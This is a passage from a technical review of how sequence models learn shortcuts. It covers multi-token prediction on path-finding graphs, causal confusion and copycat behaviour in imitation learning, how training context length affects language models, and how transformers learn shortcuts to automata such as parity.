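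Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of the lookup with a different method in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. During training, they gave the model extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead. They removed these outputs at test time, so the model wrote one token at a time as usual. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. Training the model to predict one additional token gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples.

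Huang and colleagues tested whether the extra output merely blocked the lookup by using a binary tree, where every node on the route has two outgoing edges, so the current node doesn't determine the next one. Ordinary training now improved with more data, but predicting several tokens still worked better in most settings. They traced the advantage in a small two-layer model, on arms of three nodes. There, training the extra output to predict the goal teaches the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads to it. With ordinary training, the first layer's training signal depends on the second layer's behavior, and neither layer learns its part.

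The gains outside path-finding varied widely. On 3-SAT, a logic task in which the model must choose true or false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use the method. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that three ways of predicting several tokens all made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse on a collection of synthetic short stories.

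### Causal confusion in imitation learning

In imitation learning, a policy (a program that chooses actions for a robot or a car) learns from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. This is much like next-token training with actions in place of tokens, and it has the same mismatch between training, when any history in the input comes from the expert, and use, when it comes from the policy's own behaviour.

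de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that receives an image of both the road and the dashboard can predict braking from the light. On the road this is useless, because the light comes on only after the policy has braked. If the designers cover the dashboard, the policy has to respond to the pedestrian in front of the car instead. De Haan and colleagues use the term "causal confusion" for this kind of error, in which a policy mistakes something that merely accompanies an action for its cause.

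They deliberately created the same problem in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, such policies either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without the extra information or never matched them.

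de Haan and colleagues also draw on an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

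This experiment is closer to what Han and colleagues describe than the path-star task is, because additional context improved predictions on familiar data but made behaviour worse. However, it compared some history with none, not a long history with a short one, and the harmful information may be very recent.

### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that the previous action causes the problem in many such cases. Suppose a recording contains 100 decisions at a traffic light, and the driver switches from braking to accelerating once, when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts all but one of these decisions correctly, but a car controlled by it would never pull away. More recordings of the same kind would not change its accuracy. As in the path-star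 task, a policy that also watches the light does score better on the training objective, but only because of one decision among many easy ones.

This copycat problem should arise when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from its input. The input doesn't need to list those actions, because two successive camera images can show whether the car was already moving.

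To test the idea, Wen and colleagues trained policies on six simulated robot tasks, giving them the current and previous observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The squared prediction error was about eight times lower for a hopping robot and nearly 40 times lower for a humanoid. The policies also tended to perform worse relative to the expert in tasks where this difference was larger, although six tasks are too few to measure the relationship well. Some of the running robots never started to move.

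Their remedy adds a second network, trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal signals. Training penalises the policy when this network predicts the previous action better than it could from the correct next action alone. This improved performance on various tasks, but the designer must know in advance which piece of information causes the problem.

### Would unlimited demonstrations solve it?

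Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal explanation and attribute the problem to feedback. A policy's small mistake changes its next input, and the policy soon faces situations that are rare or absent in the demonstrations. If a policy errs with probability ε in familiar situations, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε, because one error may cause errors at every later step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes. A policy that recovers after each error would make about Tε, or 0.1.

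On this account, unlimited data solves the problem if the policy is flexible enough to represent the expert, has access to everything that influenced the expert, and trains on demonstrations that cover every situation. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behavioural cloning gave excellent results on the usual benchmarks, where they thought these conditions held. They accept that cloning can fail even with infinite data when the expert acted on information the policy lacks.

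The coverage condition is the hard one to meet. A careful driver almost never brakes at a green light for no reason, so even a million hours of careful driving might not show how to recover from doing so. More hours from the same driver would barely help, but a few recordings of mistakes and recoveries might. "Unlimited data" can mean endless examples of careful driving or data that also include the situations a policy's own actions lead to, and only the second supports the optimistic answer.

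In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) used about 5.5 million frames from an expert program to train a drone policy to fly through simulated forests. The policy's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of 60 missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the previous command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. When Lee retrained the policy without the previous command, it copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

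Lee then used DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations that the policy itself reaches, which is the kind of data needed under the feedback explanation. The policy completed 38 of 180 missions, and further rounds did not improve it. It still copied its previous command on the expert's frames, but it used the image more on frames from its own flights. So better coverage helped but did not remove the shortcut. Lee trained each version only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance.

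Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a shortcut that they say "no amount of data removes". They keep a robot's existing model fixed and add a small module to correct its actions. When a human operator takes over, the module learns to output the operator's action minus the action the model proposed. If the module receives the proposed action as input, it can subtract that action exactly and cancel the model's contribution. It then has to learn the operator's whole action, which a small module does badly from few examples. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, success fell from 57.5% without correction to 40% with such a module. When the module did not receive the proposed action, success rose to 95%.

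The proof shows that the module faces the same problem as ordinary behavioural cloning, but not that the result must be bad. With enough varied demonstrations and a large enough module, cloning the operator would work, and the cancelled model would no longer matter. The shortcut remains with any amount of data, but it may stop being harmful.

### Are spurious correlations the real problem with long histories?

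In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) investigated why long histories hurt robot policies. They used tasks that require memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons that change places in each trial. In simulation, policies with a history did better than earlier work had suggested, but still clearly worse than a policy that was given the number of buttons already pressed.

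One reason was that their policies predicted 50 future actions at a time. The researchers tested how accurately they could read the number of buttons pressed from a policy's internal signals. On the expert's recordings, this worked well for policies trained to predict either 10 or 50 actions. On the policies' own attempts, the error grew 7.2-fold for the 10-action policies and 2.9-fold for the 50-action policies. The 50-action policies did better even when they carried out only 10 actions before predicting again, so the benefit came from training. The result resembles the gain from multi-token prediction in the path-star task.

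Next they trained the policy to work out how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needs to remember. Accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The policy had learned to infer the count from cues that were unreliable in its own attempts. For example, if the demonstrators pressed buttons at a steady pace, it might have inferred the count from elapsed time.

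Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is poor coverage. If events can go two ways at each moment, there are about a thousand possible histories after 10 moments and a million after 20, and expert demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of them. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that longer contexts lie further from their nearest training example. Poor coverage would explain why the training data fail to rule out the spurious correlations that policies rely on, and why changing the training objective might not be enough.

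In their solution, a separate vision-language model selects a few key images, such as the moment a button goes down, to replace the full history. On four tasks with a real robot, the average success rate was 14.4% with only the current image, 12.8% with the full history and 53.6% with key images. The full history lowered success on two tasks and raised it on the other two. On one task, policies with the full history sometimes made the motions of dropping marshmallows into a bowl with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

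On a mug-swapping task, adding demonstrations at first made the policy with the full history worse, but with enough of them it matched the policy with key images. This favours the coverage explanation and suggests that some of these shortcuts disappear with sufficiently varied data. The success of key images is less decisive evidence, because selecting them both reduces the number of possible inputs and removes irrelevant details that a policy could rely on.

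Other studies find different causes. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that recent robot policies often make too little use of past actions, the opposite of the copycat problem. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled their performance. Sobol Mark and colleagues found that this clearly helped on only two of their four real tasks, and that training the image-processing part of the policy on short histories and then freezing it hurt performance. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) also reports that predicting past actions does not always help, but that freezing the image-processing part usually does. A policy can therefore do worse with a longer history because it relies on the wrong parts of it or because it fails to use the right ones, and the success rate alone does not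 distinguish these causes.

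## Does training on longer contexts make language models worse?

Han and colleagues did not vary the context window during training. Two other groups did, training small language models from scratch on a fixed amount of text, and both found that long windows made the models worse on short tests. Other researchers found that longer contexts helped at later stages of training. These experiments bear on the exposure and learning links together, because they measure the effect of the window without identifying what the models learned. A longer window also changes how often a model trains on short texts and how quickly it learns, so a lower score does not by itself indicate spurious dependencies.

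### Shorter windows did better on web pages

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 120 million, 360 million and 1 billion parameters with context windows of 512 to 16,384 tokens. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about three passes through a collection of about 30 billion tokens of web pages, with the learning rate and the number of tokens per training step held fixed. For the largest models, the average score on nine multiple-choice benchmarks fell as the window grew. These benchmarks mostly cover school science, everyday situations and general knowledge. Models with shorter windows also had a lower loss on held-out web pages, measured with at most 512 tokens of context for every model.

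Zhu and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Most web pages are much shorter than a long window, so developers pack several into one training sequence. The team tried packing pages at random, packing related pages together, and masking, which stops attention from crossing between pages. Shorter windows did better in all three cases. Masking gave the best results, perhaps partly because it shortens the context in practice. With a window of 8,192 tokens, fewer than 1% of the masked contexts reached the limit.

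The advantage of short windows remained when the researchers removed position encoding, which gives a transformer information about where each token stands, and when they changed its settings to suit longer texts. Position encoding was another possible explanation for the advantage because a model with a short window trains more on nearby positions, and the benchmarks use mainly those.

After these checks, the models still differ in how much of their training used short contexts. Every prediction in a 512-token window uses fewer than 512 earlier tokens, compared with only about 3% of predictions in a 16,384-token window. The models with short windows had therefore spent all of their training on the kind of prediction that the loss test measured.

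### A window that grows during training

A model that has seen only short windows handles long inputs badly. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed SkyLadder, a schedule that starts with a short window, lengthens it gradually and then keeps it at its full size for the rest of training:

w(t) = min(w_e, w_s + αt)

Here w(t) is the window length in tokens at training step t, rounded down to a whole number, w_s is the starting length, w_e is the final length and α is the growth rate. The usual settings were w_s = 32, w_e = 8,192 and α = 1/8, so the window grew by one token every eight steps and reached its full length after about 65,000 of the 100,000 steps. Every training sequence contained 8,192 tokens, but a mask divided it into blocks of w(t) tokens and prevented attention between blocks.

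The table compares this schedule with a constant window, using randomly packed pages. In the long tests, a model answers questions using 30 documents or finds items in a long synthetic text. Scores are percentages.

| Model, data and final window | Short tests, constant | Short tests, growing | Long tests, constant | Long tests, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary web pages, 8K | 46.3 | 50.0 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
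| 1B, curated web pages, 8K | 52.5 | 55.2 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| 1B, curated web pages, 32K | 50.7 | 54.3 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| 3B, curated web pages, 8K | 57.0 | 60.5 | 15.8 | 19.3 |

The largest gain on the short tests was 3.7 percentage points. Training was also 13% faster with a final window of 8K and 22% faster with 32K, because attention over short blocks needs less computation.

Some additional experiments help explain the gain. In one, the researchers reversed the schedule, so the window shrank before a final stage at full length. The model scored 52.6% on the short tests, almost the same as with a constant window. The original and reversed schedules used the same mixture of window lengths and ended with 36 billion tokens at the full length of 8,192, so practice on short contexts cannot explain the gain by itself. That final stage should also have exposed both models to any harmful long-range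 links, but a model that has already learned better ways to predict may be less likely to pick them up.

The growing window also raised the average score on questions about a supplied passage from 25.5% to 30.2%, and on questions without a passage from 9.0% to 13.2%. If a constant long window had simply made the model depend too much on its context, that model should have done relatively well when the context contained the answer.

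Slower learning fits these results better. In tests with 120-million-parameter models, training with a growing window gave a lower loss on short contexts than training with a constant window. The gap was 0.096 after 12.5 billion tokens and 0.048 after 100 billion. The growing window gave a slightly lower loss with 50 billion tokens than the constant window did with 100 billion (2.771 against 2.780). The constant-window model was also worse when it could use all 8,192 tokens, the length it was trained on throughout.

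Developers often start training with a short window and extend it later. *TuringLLM* (2026) describes a main training stage at 4,096 tokens, followed by steps that extend the window to 512,000. Zhu and colleagues tested an abrupt version, with 4K windows for about 97 billion tokens and 32K windows for the last 3 billion. The model scored 52.9% on the short tests, better than with a constant 32K window but worse than with gradual growth, and only 2.7% on the long tests. So part of the harm from long windows may affect few models in actual use, but starting with a short window can leave a model weak on long tests.

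### The best window for books

Web pages are a poor source of long-range dependencies because a long window is filled mostly with unrelated pages. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, used Project Gutenberg books of at least 65,536 tokens, so a longer window always contained more of the same book. They trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, which was four passes through a collection of 2.5 billion, with windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. At each size, models trained with different windows had the same starting weights, the same number of training steps and about the same number of tokens per step.

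Performance improved as the window grew, up to a point, and then declined. The best window was about 2,048 tokens for language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and for multiple-choice questions without supporting documents. It was about 8,192 tokens for predicting ordinary text. The pattern appeared at all four model sizes, and two other kinds of position encoding gave similar curves.

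The best window also depended on the length of the test items:

| Test | Average length in tokens | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (text prediction) | 28 | 512 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN (Wikipedia text prediction) | 504 | 8,192 |

In each case, the best window was roughly 16 to 32 times the average length of the test items. This suggests that the decline is partly due to a mismatch between the context lengths used in training and testing. In a 32,768-token window, only 1.6% of predictions use fewer than 512 preceding tokens, but nearly all the test items are shorter than 512 tokens.

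To test whether length alone caused the harm, Uzunoglu and colleagues filled the windows with 512-token pieces from different books and put a marker between them. They ran this control on only the two smallest models and measured only the loss on text prediction. The loss stayed nearly flat, within 0.07 of its value at 512 tokens. Both the initial gain and the later decline therefore required distant text from the same book.

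This control also tests whether longer windows do harm by adding coincidences. Any link between the next word and tokens from another book is accidental, and longer stitched windows contain more of those tokens. If the coincidences did much damage, the loss should have risen. However, the markers may have made this test too easy, because a model can learn to ignore everything before the last marker. The control also doesn't rule out harm from regularities of the corpus, such as chapter headings that follow a pattern in these books but not elsewhere. Cutting up the books removes those regularities along with the useful links.

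The flat curve could also be due to continued training on short passages, because a model trained on stitched windows never has more than 511 useful earlier tokens, however long the window is. Uzunoglu and colleagues made both kinds of window begin equally often, but each new piece in a stitched window is also a fresh start. Too little training on short passages could therefore explain why only the coherent windows did harm. The randomly packed windows of Zhu and colleagues also contained much unrelated text, yet loss rose as those windows got longer. The reason for this difference is unclear.

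### Fine-tuning with the answer in the context

Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that a model stores less knowledge in its weights when its training context supplies that knowledge. They call this the "Information Abundance Paradox". To test it directly, they varied how relevant the context was while keeping its length about the same.

Researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Eight short documents came before each question. None, four or all eight were about the question and supported the correct answer, and the rest came from another subject. For example, a question about which illness resembles anxiety might follow a relevant document about overactive thyroid glands or an unrelated one about how companies set prices. The researchers then tested each model on new questions with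 documents that supported the correct answer, with documents that supported a wrong answer, and with no documents.

The percentages below are averages over the four subjects.

| Model | Relevant documents in training | Test with support | Test with conflict | Test without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0 | 47.7 | 25.6 | 28.6 |
| 0.6B | 4 | 72.9 | 11.0 | 26.1 |
| 0.6B | 8 | 73.8 | 8.9 | 23.2 |
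| 4B | 0 | 81.2 | 39.0 | 54.4 |
| 4B | 4 | 87.6 | 22.2 | 51.4 |
| 4B | 8 | 87.8 | 22.3 | 49.1 |
| 14B | 0 | 86.3 | 43.0 | 64.7 |
| 14B | 4 | 89.8 | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 14B | 8 | 89.8 | 28.5 | 58.4 |

Training with relevant documents improved performance when the test documents were reliable but hurt it in the conflict test and the test without documents. The effect was largest in the conflict test, but the drop without documents is more informative about stored knowledge. Without documents, the 14B model scored 63.5% before fine-tuning and about five points lower after training with eight relevant documents. The 8B model's drop was small and not statistically significant.

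Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether an unfamiliar format caused the drop, since every question in these models' training had followed eight documents. They put eight irrelevant documents before the test questions. Models trained with eight relevant documents scored within half a point of their result with no documents, so the format was not the cause.

Although the study is about long contexts, its fine-tuning contexts usually totaled only around 200 tokens. Each had eight "documents", and each document was a single sentence written by one of Google's Gemini models. The experiment is good evidence that relevant context can displace learning, but it provides little evidence about the effect of distance.

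This result is also a doubtful example of a spurious dependency. "Context reliance" describes it better than an accidental link between distant tokens, because a document that answers the question is normally a valid reason to give that answer. The link does fail when the data changes, since a model that follows the documents goes wrong when they are misleading. But the training examples contained no misleading documents, so the model could not learn from them when to distrust one.

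### How context can replace stored knowledge

Uzunoglu and colleagues give a mathematical account of why this substitution is possible. Let τ be the task behind the training data, W the trained weights and ρ the highest average error we are willing to accept. The mutual information I(W; τ) measures, in bits, how much the weights reveal about the task. For a context of k tokens, they define

ℐ_k(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) that allows an average error of at most ρ

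They call this the parametric information frontier. Their proposition is that a longer context never raises it:

ℐ_m(ρ) ≤ ℐ_k(ρ) whenever m > k

The proof is that a model with m tokens of context can ignore the extra tokens and predict exactly as a model with k tokens would, using the same weights. So the amount of information that is enough for the shorter context is also enough for the longer one, and the extra tokens may reduce the amount needed.

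Suppose a company encodes all its messages with one of 1,024 equally likely codebooks. A model that has to decode every message without seeing the codebook needs 10 bits in its weights to identify the right one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each document starts with the codebook and the context window includes it, the model can look it up and needs none of those bits in its weights.

The proposition concerns only the minimum that a model could store, so training might still lead a model with the longer window to memorise the codebook. The two sides of the inequality can also be equal, for example when the extra tokens are useless. The result does not distinguish genuine dependencies from spurious ones, because either kind can lower the training error.

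#### When do examples in the context displace a rule?

To see when models take the easier route, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small transformers on four synthetic tasks. Each prompt contained worked examples of a rule and ended with a new problem. At test time, the examples followed either the correct rule or a consistent but wrong one. If the correct rule flipped every bit, for instance, the wrong examples left the bits unchanged. A model that had stored the rule should solve the final problem in both cases.

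For operations on bits and on strings of letters, longer training prompts made the models more dependent on the examples, and their performance approached random guessing when the examples were wrong. For arithmetic on digits modulo 10, in which 7 + 5 gives 2, the number of examples made no difference. Results for a cipher that shifts every digit by the same amount were also stable, except at the longest context. Testing every model on the bit task with 128 examples gave almost the same result, so the dependence came from training, not the length of the test prompt.

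The researchers suggest that models rely on the context when this gives them a simpler solution. They roughly measured complexity by the average size of the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the weights. With more examples, gradients became smaller on the two tasks where reliance on the context grew and did not fall significantly on the others. This gives the explanation some support, but gradients also shrink when a model already predicts well, so the smaller gradients could be a result of copying from the examples rather than independent evidence that copying was simpler.

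#### A shift towards attention

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Earlier research linked these feed-forward layers to stored facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the ratio of average feed-forward gradients to average attention gradients fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 with each doubling of the pretraining window. The ratio was also lower when models were fine-tuned on questions with eight relevant documents than on questions alone.

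To test for causation, they then fine-tuned only one part of the model at a time in three Qwen3 models, always with eight relevant documents. Compared with training only the feed-forward layers, training only the attention layers raised accuracy with supporting documents by 2.2 to 9.0 percentage points and lowered accuracy with conflicting documents by 5.9 to 12.0 points. Without documents, the difference was only 1.9 to 2.9 points and was significant for just one model. The choice of layers to train therefore affects how far a model follows its context, but the evidence that it affects stored knowledge is weaker.

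### When longer contexts help

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* that extending a model's usable context before fine-tuning it on mathematical solutions made it better at mathematics. They extended the context by changing a setting of the model's rotary position encoding rather than by training on longer texts. This encoding rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. A higher setting slows the rotation, so distant positions produce more familiar angles.

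Before fine-tuning, extending the context window of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the best setting lowered its accuracy on 500 competition problems from 24.4% to 17.3%. After fine-tuning, however, the extended model scored 59.4% and the original 54.8%. For a Qwen mathematics model with a 4K window, the researchers also merged in part of a model with a one-million-token window. After fine-tuning, the extended Qwen model scored 88.7% on the same problems, compared with 85.0% without the extension, and 28% instead of 15% on harder problems from the AIME competition.

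A likely reason is that the solutions were long. Some fine-tuning examples reached 16,000 tokens, and on the AIME problems the extended Qwen model wrote answers about three times as long as the original's. A model needs a usable context of that size to learn from such solutions and write its own. Fine-tuned Llama models with a longer usable context also did better on short science questions, so the benefit was not limited to long inputs. But the experiment did not expose any model to more long-range correlations during pretraining, so it doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' hypothesis.

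Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, varied the examples used in fine-tuning. They trained a version of Llama-3-8B with a 512,000-token window separately on one billion tokens from each of five datasets. The three datasets with long examples gave average scores of 57.8% to 58.3% on nine short benchmarks, and the two with short examples gave 53.4% and 57.5%. Most of this difference comes from the lower-scoring short dataset, since the other scored within a point of all three long ones.

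The datasets also differed in content, which can affect scores on short tasks. *LongForge* (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama model on different collections of long examples, and the model averaged 59.9% on short tasks with one collection and 64.5% with another. That gap is larger than the one between Zheng and colleagues' best short dataset and their best long one.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on long examples relied heavily on its context, even when the context was false. They gave models a false statement, such as that the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang was a new city in the United States, and then asked whether the city was in China. A model fine-tuned on short conversations answered 99.8% of such questions correctly, while the one fine-tuned on long examples answered 50% correctly, no better than guessing. Yet the long-example model was slightly better at naming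 capital cities without misleading context (92.5% against 90.6%). It still had its stored knowledge but followed the context when the two disagreed. Mixing long and short examples reduced the problem.

Further pretraining on long texts can do little harm. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) reports that training a model that handles images and text on long material alone lowered its short-task average only from 66.5% to 65.5%. Uzunoglu and colleagues found larger losses in other models. The released long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the open model OLMo 3 did significantly worse than the short-window versions in 20 of 23 comparisons. But the long-window versions had also gone through extra training, which can damage existing abilities regardless of window length. *LongReD* (2025) found that extended versions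 of Llama-3-8B generally kept more of their accuracy on short texts when their internal signals stayed closer to those of the original.

### Short attention can train long memory

In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025), Cabannes, Beck and colleagues studied models in which half of the layers used sliding-window attention, which reaches back only a fixed number of tokens. The other half were recurrent layers, which carry a compressed memory of all the earlier text. All the training sequences had about 16,000 tokens, and only the size of the attention window varied, from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

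Among the 1.4-billion-parameter models, the one with the shortest attention window was best at finding facts in long texts. Its average accuracy over several such tests was 16 percentage points higher than that of the model with a 2,048-token window. On the easiest tests at 131,000 tokens, models with short windows found about 30% of the facts, while the model with the longest window found almost none.

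Cabannes and colleagues argue that most useful information in the training text lies within 2,048 tokens. Attention can retrieve it more precisely than the recurrent memory, so a model with a 2,048-token window has little need to train that memory. Supporting this, the model performed much like one with no recurrent layers. They also trained models with windows that switched at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model of this kind found 37.9% of the facts, compared with 29.5% for one with a fixed long window, and did equally well on short tasks.

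A short window was better on only some long tasks. On two of three more realistic benchmarks, a fixed window of 2,048 tokens did better than one of 128, although random switching beat both. The attention links in this experiment were also valid. As with the one-edge lookup in the path-star task, an easy method left a more useful one undertrained. Here the easy method stopped working because the needed fact was beyond its reach.

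### What each experiment held fixed

The experiments seem to disagree partly because "longer context" refers to different changes.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web pages | Window of 512 to 16,384 tokens | Pages, total tokens, learning rate | Practice on short contexts |
| Pretraining on books | Window of 512 to 32,768 tokens | Books, total tokens, starting weights | Practice on short contexts |
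| Fine-tuning Qwen3 | Number of relevant documents | Questions, number of documents | Very little |
| Extension before mathematical fine-tuning | Position settings or merged weights | Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on long or short examples | Dataset | Starting model, total tokens | Subjects and types of task |
| Hybrid models | Reach of attention, 128 to 2,048 tokens | Sequence length, total tokens | Use of the recurrent memory |

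Only the two pretraining experiments varied the length of the training window, which is the subject of Han and colleagues' hypothesis. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that long inputs at test time lower accuracy even when a model can retrieve all the relevant information and the input contains no distractions. That may be a weakness in how models process long inputs, but it doesn't show that long training windows caused it.

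### Spurious links, reliance or slower learning?

Context reliance is the best explanation for the fine-tuning results. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the relevance of the documents and little else, and found that the models improved with good documents and got worse without them. Zheng and colleagues found the same preference for the context in a less controlled comparison.

For pretraining on web pages, slower learning is the more likely explanation for why long windows hurt. The model trained with a constant long window did worse both with and without a passage to consult, the order of the windows mattered, and the gap narrowed as training continued. Limited data may also contribute, since Shi and colleagues found that the best window length grows with the amount of training text.

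The results on books are harder to interpret because reliance on earlier chapters and lack of practice on short passages would both lower scores on short tests. Giving the pretrained models several thousand tokens of relevant text before each question could separate the two explanations. If reliance is the problem, the models with long windows should then score higher than those with short windows. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the effect of supporting context only after fine-tuning and in the synthetic tasks.

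Spurious dependencies remain possible, but none of these experiments identified one, because none changed a single distant token to see whether the prediction changed too. For the models trained on books, it would also help to measure the loss on unseen books from the same collection. Learning patterns specific to that collection should lower the loss on those books and raise it on other texts. The results with stitched windows are evidence against coincidence as the cause, at least in very small models.

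Even if the cause were clear, the link to out-of-distribution reasoning would remain uncertain, because most of the benchmarks do not test such reasoning. Many test factual knowledge or common sense, and a model can do badly on them because it has learned less about the world. The mathematics tests require reasoning, but Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on worked solutions to mathematical problems. The conflict tests change the relation between context and answer, but they measure which source of information a model follows.

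## Do shortcuts learned on sequences fail outside the training distribution?

Shortcuts learned on sequences often fail outside the training distribution in small artificial tasks. These tasks test this directly because researchers know the correct algorithm and can generate as many unfamiliar problems as they like. Models solve most of the tasks below almost perfectly until the sequences get longer or their statistics change. The path-star task is an exception, because models fail it even on new graphs from the training distribution.

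### Simulating a machine without taking its steps

Most of these tasks involve state tracking, which means keeping a record up to date as instructions arrive, such as which cup hides a ball after a series of swaps. The record has a fixed set of possible states, and each input σₜ changes the state by the same rule δ:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

A recurrent network can apply this rule once per input. A six-layer transformer performs only six rounds of computation in one pass, so it cannot take 100 steps in sequence. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers don't need to. Each input stands for a function that turns an old state into a new one. One layer can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, the next can combine the pairs into fours, and seven layers are enough for 100 inputs because 2⁷ = 128. For many machines, a fixed number of layers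 is enough for any number of inputs. Shuffles of five objects are an exception, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean any solution with far fewer layers than steps. Such a solution can be fully correct, so it isn't necessarily a shortcut in the sense used in earlier sections. It becomes one when the model learns only part of it correctly.

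The experiments used transformers with 1 to 16 layers, trained to predict the states of 19 machines after every input in strings of 100 inputs. For every machine, at at least one depth, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. However, training was unreliable. With four layers, the best run on parity scored 100% and the median run scored 80.9%.

### Parity by counting

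In the parity task, the state is 0 after an even number of 1s and 1 after an odd number. For the string 101101, a model can track it in two ways:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, updated one bit at a time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The step-by-step rule flips the state at each 1 and keeps it at each 0. The counting rule counts the 1s and checks whether the total is even. A single transformer layer can apply the counting rule by attending evenly to the whole string to count the 1s and using its feed-forward part to convert the count into a parity.

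The weak point is converting the count of 1s into its parity. The output has to alternate between 0 and 1 as the count rises, and an ordinary feed-forward layer has to learn each change separately, in effect storing a table with one entry per count. If no training string contains more than six 1s, training doesn't determine the entry for seven. The step-by-step rule, by contrast, has only four cases (two states and two possible bits), and almost any training string contains all of them.

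Liu and colleagues looked for this weakness by training models on 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. The number of 1s in such a string is usually close to 20, and a string with exactly two 1s turns up about once in 1.4 billion. They then tested the models on strings in which the chance of each bit being 1 ranged from 5% to 95%. At 5%, more than a quarter of the strings have exactly two 1s. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the chance moved away from 50%, while an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate.

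The transformers also did worse when the researchers varied the number of 1s directly, as the counting explanation predicts. The researchers inferred the counting from these errors and did not trace it inside the models.

The models did worse on low counts than on high ones, which is surprising because every training string passes through low counts near its beginning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate counts with positions, for example a count of two with the start of a string. Shifting the position numbers by random amounts during training made the models much better at low counts. The association between count and position comes close to a spurious dependency as defined in the first section, because it holds in the training strings but not in the test strings.

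The transformers also failed on strings longer than 40 bits, although random shifts helped here too. Their high accuracy on familiar strings did not show which algorithm they were using, because the step-by-step rule and an incomplete table of counts give the same answers on nearly all the training data.

### A scratchpad and a preference for recent tokens

A scratchpad lets a model write intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues wrote the correct state after each bit in the training strings, and at test time the model had to fill in the states itself. It needed only the latest bit and the previous state to find the next one.

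The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings, because a model can keep counting bits instead of using the written states. The researchers therefore added a recency bias, a penalty on attention that grows with distance. With both changes, the transformer handled unfamiliar proportions of 1s and strings of up to 128 bits. A recency bias should not help without the scratchpad, because parity depends equally on every bit.

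The result gives some support to Han and colleagues' idea that a short reach can encourage reusable reasoning, provided the model has written what it needs in nearby tokens. However, the bias only discouraged attention to distant tokens, and the training strings were no shorter. The model also lost the shortcut's speed advantage because it had to write the states one at a time.

### Remembering one bit

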